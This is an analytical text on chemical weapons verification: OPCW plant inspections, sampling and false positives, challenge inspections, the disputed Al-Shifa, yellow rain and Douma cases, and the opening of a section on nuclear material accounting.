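A routine inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, and up to six if they plan to take samples. Their mandate is to check the site's declaration and to confirm that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals there or diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited uses. They arrive knowing little about the plant, so the company first briefs them on its history, layout and products.

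The inspectors then tour the site and ask to see production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and often the first-aid room and fire station. The company may cover equipment or remove papers that have nothing to do with the Convention, which is called managed access. But the British guide warns that firms which do this routinely will arouse suspicion. When Britain held practice inspections at government sites, teams also grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, so staff behaviour is evidently a poor way to tell violators from innocent plants.

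Much of the inspectors' work on scheduled chemicals is drawing up a mass balance, which compares what came into the plant or was made there with what left it or was used up. Suppose a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, makes 40, uses 30 in its own products and sells 12, so it should have 3 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 2, the missing tonne may have gone into waste, or someone may have misread a gauge, and the inspectors need to check such explanations before they consider diversion. At Schedule 2 sites, the balance covers the previous three years. At plants that make unscheduled chemicals, inspectors verify only the previous year's total output.

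The OPCW grades whatever does not match:

- "Gather further information" covers small errors, such as a wrong address or product code, and is common.
- An "issue requiring further attention" covers serious omissions, such as an undeclared plant, and is fairly rare.
- An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not complete the mass balance or could not rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, because records or access were lacking. It is very rare.

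A failed check shows only that inspectors have not cleared the plant. A firm that has lost its invoices can produce an uncertainty as easily as a firm that is hiding them. According to the UK government, an uncertainty suggests to other member states that the inspected country is not complying, but that inference is too strong. The United States made the same mistake about Soviet nuclear tests.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out all 200 industry inspections it had planned, in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at plants making unlisted chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The director-general gave the Executive Council these totals but not the number of inspections that ended in each grade of discrepancy, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

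The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that it might not reach the 2026 figure. A budget shortfall has since become the more pressing problem. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in late November, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

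### Testing a sample

Inspectors seldom take samples. They did so on six missions in 2025, about 3 percent of the total. They sample most often at Schedule 2 sites. IUPAC found that records and explanations from staff nearly always satisfied inspectors. It still considered the right to sample essential, because a firm that knows inspectors may test its tanks has a reason to declare their contents accurately.

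Plant workers take the sample while the inspectors and government escorts watch. In the procedure the OPCW laboratory described in about 2014, the team divides each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, so it can test the same material as the inspectors if a dispute arises. The inspectors analyse two on site and set aside the other five in case outside laboratories need them.

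The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube. Different chemicals take different times to get through, so they come out one after another. The mass spectrometer then breaks each one into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. To identify each chemical, software compares its fragment pattern and travel time with a library of known chemicals.

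In 2002, IUPAC judged the 24 hours allowed for inspections at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites too short for sampling and analysis. By 2015, the OPCW had sped up sample preparation and analysis, and inspectors now sometimes take samples at these sites too.

Deciding how sensitive the test should be is harder. A mandate may ask inspectors to confirm that a chemical is absent, but no instrument can show that the amount is exactly zero. In practice, "absent" means below some detection limit, and in 2002 the member states had not explicitly agreed on one. IUPAC argued that routine inspections do not need extreme sensitivity, because well-chosen samples from a plant producing a scheduled chemical would contain fairly high levels of it or its by-products. A less sensitive test would also not detect faint traces that may have drifted in from elsewhere. The argument is sound for a plant that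 is still producing the chemical, but weaker for one that stopped long before the inspectors came.

### What a restricted library leaves out

A full chemical analysis could show a competitor how a company makes its products. Some firms therefore require a restricted mode, in which the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's database of chemicals relevant to the Convention. Inspectors see the names of only the chemicals that match, so others, such as solvents and catalysts that could reveal trade secrets, stay unidentified.

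IUPAC praised database matching of this kind as a way to serve the Convention without exposing business secrets. But the instrument can recognise only compounds that are in its database. The database grew from just over 1,000 compounds in 2002 to more than 5,000 around 2014, yet the OPCW laboratory acknowledged that it might still lack the scheduled chemical that a plant was making. The schedules cover whole families of related compounds, and many of those compounds have no recorded fingerprint.

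The definition of a chemical weapon creates a larger gap. The ban is based on purpose, so an unlisted poison made for use in war is just as illegal as a Schedule 1 nerve agent, but a routine instrument search for scheduled chemicals is not designed to find it. To detect such a poison, inspectors have to rely on records, interviews and their judgment of whether the plant makes commercial sense.

The restriction can also make false alarms harder to resolve. If the software returns a doubtful match, a wider commercial library might show that an ordinary industrial chemical fits better, but the analyst cannot search one in restricted mode. IUPAC suggested adding commercial databases limited to agreed substances, which would help with such cases, with some loss of secrecy.

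### False positives and the laboratories

The OPCW laboratory called false positives and impurities from manufacturing the biggest challenge in its sampling work. Sometimes the instrument reports a chemical that is not in the sample, because a harmless compound has a similar fingerprint. In other cases the chemical is present because a lawful process created a little of it as an impurity. Many weapons agents also break down quickly, so analysts search for their residues, but a legal product such as a pesticide may leave the same or a similar residue.

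False matches become more likely as the library grows. Checking a sample with 100 components against a library of 5,000 chemicals takes 500,000 comparisons. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match (an invented figure), the software would report an average of one false match in every two samples. A second, independent test that wrongly confirmed one in 100 of these matches would cut this to one in every 200 samples.

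This is why laboratories working for the OPCW must confirm a chemical's identity with at least two different techniques that give the same result. Besides mass spectrometry, they may use infrared spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by the light they absorb, or nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the response of atomic nuclei to a magnetic field. They may also compare the sample with a pure specimen of the suspected chemical. When inspectors do send a sample away, it goes to at least two laboratories, which work independently.

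None of these steps helps when the chemical is present for an innocent reason. Using two techniques and two laboratories only makes inspectors more certain that the impurity is there, much as adding seismic stations made overestimates of Soviet test yields more precise without correcting them. To tell an impurity from a weapons programme, inspectors have to go back to the plant and find out whether its declared process could have produced that much of the chemical.

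Inspectors can send samples away from Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites only if the inspected state agrees, and some governments are reluctant to let samples leave the country. Companies also worry that a fully equipped foreign laboratory will learn more than the restricted software used on site would have shown.

The OPCW regularly tests its laboratories by having them identify the chemicals in samples prepared by others. A laboratory that overlooks a chemical gets a lower grade, but one that reports a relevant chemical that is not there fails the whole test. The scoring therefore treats a false alarm as the worse mistake. Seismic screening for nuclear tests is more concerned with avoiding misses. Both choices make sense at their own stage, because a seismic event that fails screening joins thousands of others awaiting a closer look, while a confirmed laboratory finding can lead straight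 to an accusation.

The tests are demanding enough that in January 2015, 8 of the OPCW's 21 designated laboratories for environmental samples were suspended for poor results. By March 2026 the OPCW had 29 such laboratories in 24 countries (OPCW, 2026). But the tests have mostly covered scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products at parts per million, so a good score is weak evidence of a laboratory's skill with fainter traces or unlisted poisons. Toxins are another weak spot because the usual instrument is not suited to them. In a first trial test on saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, 23 of 28 laboratories earned full marks.

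### The inspection nobody has asked for

Routine inspections cover only sites that states have declared. Under the Convention, any member state that suspects another of a violation may also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice. The inspection team is usually larger than a routine one and may work around the clock for up to 84 hours.

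The voting rule favours the accuser, because the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. An abstention therefore helps the accuser, whereas under the test ban it would help the accused.

Yet in almost three decades no state has requested a challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) mentions political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The first inspection might also prove little. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions but might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. If they found nothing, the accuser would look reckless and the accused state would look innocent, even if it had violated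 the treaty and cleared the site in time.

By 2002, some officials and analysts feared that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose its credibility and stop deterring violators unless someone used it soon. The US government put more weight on the threat of an inspection. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, called challenge inspections a deterrent to would-be violators and a way to establish facts, and rejected the idea that requesting one was an abuse of power. On this view, the right can deter violations without being used, as long as a would-be violator believes that inspectors could arrive at short notice.

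The lack of requests fits either view, but their absence after specific accusations fits the second less well. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention but never asked for an inspection there. Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay and did not ask for one either. This record gives a violator good reason to doubt that the next accuser will request an inspection. Trial inspections have kept the procedure in working order, though most involved only about ten inspectors. Planners of a 2002 exercise about a large fictional plant assumed that inspecting it would take 30 inspectors, and that paying for them would mean fewer routine visits.

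States have preferred milder steps. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used the Convention's clarification procedure to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. By March 2026 the director-general had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The OPCW's staff have no authority to open such a case themselves.

### One soil sample from Khartoum

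An earlier accusation against Sudan led to a military attack without an inspection. On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. US officials said the factory was linked to production of the nerve agent VX and to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had secretly collected near the factory months earlier. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a precursor of VX. Officials argued that EMPTA had no commercial use, so its presence pointed to weapons. They also cited intelligence about contacts between the plant's managers and Iraqi weapons scientists, and about bin Laden's investments in Sudan.

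Critics offered several innocent explanations. The laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide or its residue for EMPTA, since some pesticides have a similar structure. If EMPTA was present, it could have come from somewhere other than the factory, because soil near a factory collects whatever people spill, spray or carry past. EMPTA also falls under Schedule 2, the category for chemicals with limited commercial use, and researchers had looked into civilian applications. The argument for a civilian use is weak, since critics could show little or no commercial production.

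The factory did make medicines for people and animals, which some US officials at first denied. The denial damaged their credibility more than their case, because a plant can make both legal drugs and a weapons precursor. The owner's lawyers later hired an American chemist, who tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. But the chemist was working for an interested party and took the samples after the missile strike.

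Above all, the American case lacked a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled the sample between the ground and the laboratory. Nobody from Sudan or a neutral organisation watched the agent collect the sample. Sudan received no portion to test for itself, and no second laboratory chosen by an international body repeated the analysis. Outsiders therefore could not rule out contamination, a mix-up or a dishonest agent. The CIA may have had good reason to trust its source, but it could not explain that reason to anyone else without exposing the source.

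The soil sample might have justified an inspection, but it was far too little evidence for an attack, which should require stronger proof than any accusation. A challenge inspection was impossible at the time because Sudan did not join the Convention until 1999. After the strike, Sudan asked the United Nations to investigate, and the United States opposed the request. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the later al-Qaeda attacks, reported that President Clinton and senior advisers still defended their judgement and pointed to the soil sample. The commission added that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The best place to look for such evidence was the plant itself, which the strike had destroyed six years earlier.

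## Investigating alleged chemical attacks: yellow rain and Syria

Investigators of an alleged chemical attack start with an accusation, whereas inspectors who visit a chemical plant usually have no reason to suspect a violation. The investigators have to establish whether an attack took place, which chemical caused the harm and who released it. They often reach the site weeks after the alleged attack, if at all, and may have to rely on samples collected by one side in the war. Disease, smoke and ordinary explosives can also cause many of the same symptoms as a chemical weapon.

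### The yellow rain accusation

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. It accused the Soviet Union of supplying trichothecenes, toxins made by certain moulds, to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. It said these allies had used the toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and resistance fighters in Cambodia. Two State Department reports listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1982. Hmong refugees most often described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres wide.

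Haig's physical evidence was a single sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia, which one laboratory had tested. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified memos to trace how the result became public. Sharon Watson, the army toxicologist who had suggested looking for trichothecenes, agreed with her colleagues that it was "ill-advised" to release the finding before another test had confirmed it. A State Department official advised Haig to keep it from the press until the speech, for "the maximum impact". An embassy doctor had already examined patients from the Cambodian incident and attributed their illness to malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue.

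### Laboratories that disagreed

The University of Minnesota laboratory later reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in samples from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University also reported them in a yellow powder from Laos. Government laboratories then tried and failed to confirm these results. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that the US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French laboratories also found none.

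Three laboratories tested portions of the same yellow material from Laos, known as C-168-81. The Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, its highest figure for any sample. The Army and Porton Down laboratories should have been able to detect a few parts per million, but found nothing.

Meselson and Robinson suspect that the samples were contaminated at the Minnesota laboratory. The laboratory had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled far larger amounts of them than were found in the samples, so traces could have got in. The Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every test to avoid contamination.

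Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins had broken down before the government laboratories tested the samples. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) cites a US Navy researcher's finding that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But this explanation also casts doubt on the positive results. Minnesota received sample C-168-81 seven months after the alleged attack and still reported its highest level. In monkeys, the substance T-2 turns into was a useful sign of poisoning in the blood for only about six hours, but most refugees from Laos gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

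The investigators also had too few controls, which are samples from people or places with no link to an attack. Investigators need controls to measure a test's false alarm rate. The State Department said its controls contained no trichothecenes, but the Minnesota laboratory did not adequately report how many it had tested. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by an army medical intelligence analyst that lists 24 of 146 controls as positive, a false alarm rate of 16 percent.

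Katz and Singer's 2007 defence of the broader accusation, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reports instead that all the American controls were negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive. If both counts are right, 18 percent of alleged victims and 16 percent of controls tested positive, so the test barely distinguished the two groups. But both accounts give a total of 146, which suggests that they may describe the same people under different labels. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples no longer exist.

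A correct detection could also have had an innocent cause. The US government insisted that these toxins did not occur naturally in the region, but British scientists later found trichothecenes in Thai food crops. Canadian investigators found them in the blood of 5 of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported an attack. Watson objected that these people ate refrigerated food, on which mould can produce T-2, and so were a poor comparison for mountain villagers. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the American controls, because investigators had not checked that those people ate the same food as the alleged victims.

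### Pollen in every sample

American officials had been collecting the yellow material since 1979, but nobody identified its main ingredient until January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under a microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples, all of which consisted mainly of pollen. US officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added the pollen so that the toxins would lodge in victims' lungs, and Watson called it a "clever mixture". But the dried spots showed no tendency to turn into inhalable dust.

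Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mix of pollen, even on one leaf, which would be strange for a factory product. The grains were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it. Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee faeces.

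At the time, nobody knew whether these bees defecated in large groups. In March 1984 Seeley, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul saw it happen in Thailand. Bees flying too high to see easily left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Similar showers had frightened villagers in China's Jiangsu province in 1976. Some thought aircraft had sprayed poison, but Chinese scientists found pollen in the spots and traced them to bees.

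Bee droppings explain the yellow samples very well. Although they don't explain the reported deaths, they make the witnesses less credible, because it is hard to see how people could have watched a lethal spray fall on their village and then collected only bee droppings.

### Questioning the witnesses again

Early interviewers spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and used a questionnaire that assumed the attacks had happened. In November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments began questioning refugees in Thailand more carefully. One man had said he saw six people die in a chemical attack, but he admitted to the team that he had been far away in the jungle and had only heard about it. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and said he had never seen one.

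Between December 1983 and June 1984, the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Nobody recovered a chemical munition. The US government did not publicly acknowledge the team's negative conclusions. Meselson and Robinson learned about them from declassified telegrams.

The United Nations had started its own inquiry in December 1980. Laos and Vietnam refused to let the experts visit the alleged attack sites, so they had to rely on interviews with refugees. Two years later the experts reported that the allegations were unproven, but that they could not disregard "circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use of some sort of toxic chemical". The report was inconclusive mainly because of what the experts could not investigate, and neither side can fairly cite it as support.

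### The remaining case for yellow rain

Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and divided the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records and intelligence reports. They scored each block on its reliability and on how strongly it supported three explanations. Deliberate attacks had the highest average score, 7.6 out of 10, against 5.4 for natural causes and 3 for fabrication. Their claim was much weaker than Haig's. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not identify the substance, source or purpose.

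They also point to evidence that bees cannot explain. A quarter of the 766 alleged attacks in their data did not involve aircraft, and 69 were in Afghanistan, where nobody has reported such bee flights. Some samples that tested positive contained no pollen. From 1979 to 1982, more than 60 percent of refugee reports matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths.

These points count against bees as a complete explanation, but they are weak evidence of chemical attacks. Reports would match known battles just as well if villagers had come under ordinary attack and blamed chemicals for their illnesses. Several of the 12 blocks also depend heavily on what refugees said, so one mistaken belief could raise several scores at once. Tucker reports that Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearing for CIA director that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been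 "false".

Katz and Singer trust testimony from before 1983 more than later testimony, because refugees later learned that victims might receive benefits. Meselson and Robinson trust the later interviews more because the questioning was better. Tucker leaves open the possibility that some unidentified chemical was used, perhaps one meant to incapacitate people. The evidence doesn't rule that out, but it gives no sound support to the charge that the Soviet Union supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia.

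### Syria: separate teams for what and who

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but reports of chemical attacks continued.

In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council gave that task to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which started from the mission's findings. The mechanism found that the Islamic State group had used sulfur mustard at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and that Syrian government forces had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018, *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and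 storage*). Some states disputed the finding on Khan Shaykhun, and the mechanism's mandate ended in November 2017.

In June 2018 the OPCW's member states told its director-general to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team now does this work. It investigates cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used and the earlier mechanism reached no final conclusion.

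Identifying who carried out a chemical attack takes more evidence than confirming that one happened. Blood tests may show that people inhaled sarin, but investigators need flight records, munition fragments or witnesses to find out who released it. The OPCW's *Investigative Science and Technology* (2019), a report by its scientific advisers, warns that sample analysis alone will seldom be enough to establish responsibility.

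### How strong are "reasonable grounds"?

Both OPCW teams ask whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened. The table compares this standard with two that courts commonly use.

| Standard | What it requires | Common use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Enough reliable and consistent information for a prudent person to believe it | UN inquiries; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
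| More likely than not | A probability above 50 percent | Civil lawsuits |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other reasonable explanation | Criminal convictions |

"Reasonable grounds" has no agreed percentage, and lawyers usually treat it as the lowest of the three standards of proof. But it is only a minimum, so a finding may rest on much stronger evidence. The Joint Investigative Mechanism gave readers more information by grading its evidence as "sufficient", "substantial" or "overwhelming".

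A low standard of proof matters most when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose investigators think it 80 percent likely that chlorine caused the deaths. If it did, they think it 80 percent likely that the chlorine came from a particular cylinder, and if that is also true, 80 percent likely that a helicopter dropped the cylinder. The whole account is then only 51 percent likely, which barely meets the civil standard and falls far short of the criminal one.

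*Weapons of war or ravages of nature* (1992), a commentary on such investigations, notes that there is no agreed standard of proof. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that intelligence cannot meet courtroom standards and that waiting for proof of yellow rain would have put thousands of lives at risk. Tucker suggests that the standard should depend on the severity of the response. Evidence that makes a violation more likely than not may be enough to express concern or request an inspection, while sanctions should require something close to criminal proof.

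Tucker also argues that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful methods, not from careless work. In the yellow rain case, doubt had both causes. The US government lacked proof partly because the war zone was inaccessible, but also because it made its accusation before a second laboratory had checked the main result.

In April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A year later, the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, without waiting for proof to a criminal standard. This was defensible because the penalty was mild and reversible.

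### Who handled the sample

Like the soil sample from Al-Shifa, the yellow rain samples had no reliable chain of custody. Refugees gathered most of them and passed them to relief workers or officials, so someone could have switched or contaminated them on the way.

The Fact-Finding Mission had a similar problem at Khan Shaykhun, which it judged too dangerous to visit. It took blood from patients who had reached a neighbouring country, but other people had collected the soil and other environmental samples. The mission could not vouch for how those samples were handled before it received them, so it compared them with other evidence. The Syrian government, which denied responsibility, also supplied samples from the site, and these contained traces of sarin too. This agreement between opposing sides makes it much less likely that one of them planted sarin in its samples, but it does not show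 who carried out the attack.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism found that hospitals had recorded 57 patients from Khan Shaykhun as arriving before the attack. It did not establish whether this came from poor record-keeping or an attempt to stage an attack, but judged that the discrepancy did not undermine its main findings. The Mechanism was right to publish it, because readers could then weigh it for themselves.

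Custody also matters after a sample reaches the laboratory, because a dispute may last for years. Timperley and colleagues, who advised the OPCW on storage, wrote that it must be able to keep samples for several years and still analyse them accurately. Their claim that results from the OPCW's designated laboratories would "always be scientifically accurate" is too confident, because it had suspended more than a third of them for poor test results in 2015.

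### Why chlorine is harder to prove than sarin

Sarin has almost no legal use outside research and protective testing, so finding it in a victim's blood is strong evidence of a crime. Sarin also attaches to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can detect it long after the free sarin has gone. Timperley and colleagues note that two OPCW laboratories used such traces to confirm a fatal sarin poisoning from 2013.

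Chlorine is legal and widespread. Waterworks use it to purify water, factories use it to make plastics, and many homes contain bleach that releases it. The Convention does not list it in any schedule, but using it to kill or injure people is still illegal.

Chlorine gas disperses quickly, and much of what remains turns into chloride, which is part of ordinary salt. The lung damage it causes can resemble other injuries, and no blood test for it is as specific as those for sarin. Investigators can look for chlorine-containing compounds in wood or other materials near a suspected release. But bleach can produce some of the same compounds, so investigators need control samples from similar places nearby.

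A chlorine case therefore depends heavily on evidence from outside the laboratory, such as gas cylinders, damage to buildings, witness accounts and symptoms. Each of these can have another explanation, and people disagree about how to combine them. They may dispute whether a chlorine attack happened at all, as well as who was responsible, which is the main question in sarin cases.

### Comparing sarin with Syria's stockpile

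Chemical forensics uses the minor ingredients of a sample to work out how someone made it and where it may have come from. A batch of sarin, for example, contains impurities from its raw materials and production method, and may also contain additives.

Because Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, the OPCW had samples of the country's main sarin precursor, taken before the precursor was destroyed, to compare with samples from later attacks. Laboratories working for the Joint Investigative Mechanism found several unusual impurities in the precursor and related compounds in the samples from Khan Shaykhun. The Khan Shaykhun samples also contained an additive that Syria had declared as part of its process. The additive has civilian uses, so it is weak evidence on its own, but together with the impurities it pointed to the Syrian stockpile. The Investigation and Identification Team later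 made a similar comparison for two sarin attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017.

Forensic scientists can express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(match if the sarin came from the stockpile) / P(match if it came from elsewhere).

Multiplying the odds before the comparison by this ratio gives the odds after it. If sarin from the stockpile would always match and one in 100 batches from elsewhere would match by chance, the ratio is 100. Odds of one to one that the sarin came from the stockpile would then become 100 to one.

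It is hard to find out how often other batches match. If chemists have only 20 batches from elsewhere and none of them match, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of such batches would match. This means the ratio is at least about 7, but it could be far higher. Ericsson's figures for seismic discriminants were low for the same reason.

This shortage of data is one of the main concerns in the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), which a group of its advisers completed in April. Attacks are rare, reference collections are small, and governments are often unwilling to share sensitive data. Weather and storage can also change a sample's impurities. The group made 19 recommendations, including exercises in which laboratories compare samples from a realistic scenario. Few laboratories took part in an earlier attempt to add an optional forensic sample to the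 OPCW's regular tests. Laboratories have therefore had much less practice under test conditions at tracing a chemical's origin than at identifying the chemical.

Even a perfect match can only link sarin to a production process, and someone else could have stolen the precursor or copied the process. At Khan Shaykhun, the case against the Syrian government also relied on evidence about aircraft and the crater.

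### Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus that rebels still held. Rescuers and opposition groups blamed a chemical attack by the government. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged it. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites, before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma. The Al-Shifa factory in Sudan was also attacked before an independent inspection.

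The inspectors first visited one of the sites on 21 April. By then the dead had been buried for days, and the inspectors never examined the bodies. But they collected their own samples and studied two yellow gas cylinders. One lay over a hole in the roof terrace of the building where many of the victims had died, and the other was on a bed in a top-floor apartment in another building.

In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was probably chlorine gas. Laboratories found no nerve agents or their residues. The mission could not link the victims' symptoms to one specific chemical, and its mandate did not allow it to name a perpetrator.

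Two inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an assessment that became public in May 2019 that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the mission's interim report, complained that managers had removed important doubts from the text. He argued that the chlorinated compounds were present only in very small amounts and could have had innocent sources. According to leaked records of a June 2018 meeting, toxicologists also said that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine, partly because the victims had apparently collapsed so quickly.

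The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had written the assessment without authorisation or access to all the evidence. It said that Whelan had not visited Douma and had left the organisation before the mission completed most of its analysis. The director-general, Fernando Arias, defended the final report and said that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The mission had asked three outside experts to analyse the cylinders, and their results were consistent with the cylinders having fallen from the air.

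The reply gives good reasons to prefer the later analysis, but an inspector's role does not determine whether an argument is correct. Critics, including José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, asked the organisation to let the dissenters present their case to its scientific advisers. A technical discussion in which both sides addressed the same data would have answered the dissenters better than a dispute about their roles. Yellow rain shows the danger of keeping doubts inside an organisation. In that case, however, the government's own later investigation undermined the accusation, whereas the later investigation of Douma supported the allegation of a chemical attack.

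In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It concluded that the cylinder on the roof terrace had quickly released a high concentration of chlorine into the building and killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, and new modelling of the gas and the impacts. It considered whether someone had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence that anyone had. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

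The 2023 findings address the main objections more fully than the 2019 report did. A rapid release in an enclosed space could explain why people collapsed so quickly, and the impact studies offer an alternative to Henderson's conclusion. An attack by a government helicopter is therefore the best-supported explanation. But no single sample proves it, and outsiders cannot check all the evidence because the team kept some of it confidential to protect witnesses and other sources.

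### Access since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and Syria's new authorities invited the OPCW to investigate his government's chemical weapons programme. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that it had more than 100 places to check beyond those Assad's government had declared.

The inspectors and the new authorities have since found weapons that Assad's government never declared. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW disclosed one such cache in an update on 26 May. By September, the OPCW had confirmed that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such efforts since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according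 to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

For years, OPCW staff had reported gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration but could not explain them. The discoveries show that some of the suspicion was justified. Monitors seldom learn the truth about an unresolved discrepancy, and they did so here only because the government fell. The bombs do not show who carried out any particular attack, but laboratories could use chemicals from undeclared stocks as additional reference samples.

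Documents may be more useful for disputed cases such as Douma. The Syrian state news agency reports that the government has given the OPCW about 100,000 of them (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, so investigators will need to check that the documents are genuine and complete. Flight orders or munitions records from April 2018 would be especially valuable because they could confirm or contradict the 2023 finding without relying on the disputed cylinders.

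## Accounting for plutonium and uranium in bulk-handling plants

Inspectors at a chemical plant draw up a mass balance and try to explain any discrepancies. Nuclear inspectors do the same with plutonium and uranium, but they also have a statistical rule for how large a discrepancy must be to trigger an alarm. Anyone can use that rule to calculate how much plutonium a large plant could lose before detection became likely.

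Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material. At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies because the material stays inside them. Bulk-handling plants instead process the material as powder, liquid or gas (IAEA, 2022). Some of these plants enrich uranium or make it into fuel. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, and other plants mix that plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel.

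The accounts of a bulk-handling plant lead to a single number, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory.

The part in brackets is the amount the plant should hold according to its records. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left, so if its staff measure only 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the staff measured more than the records show.

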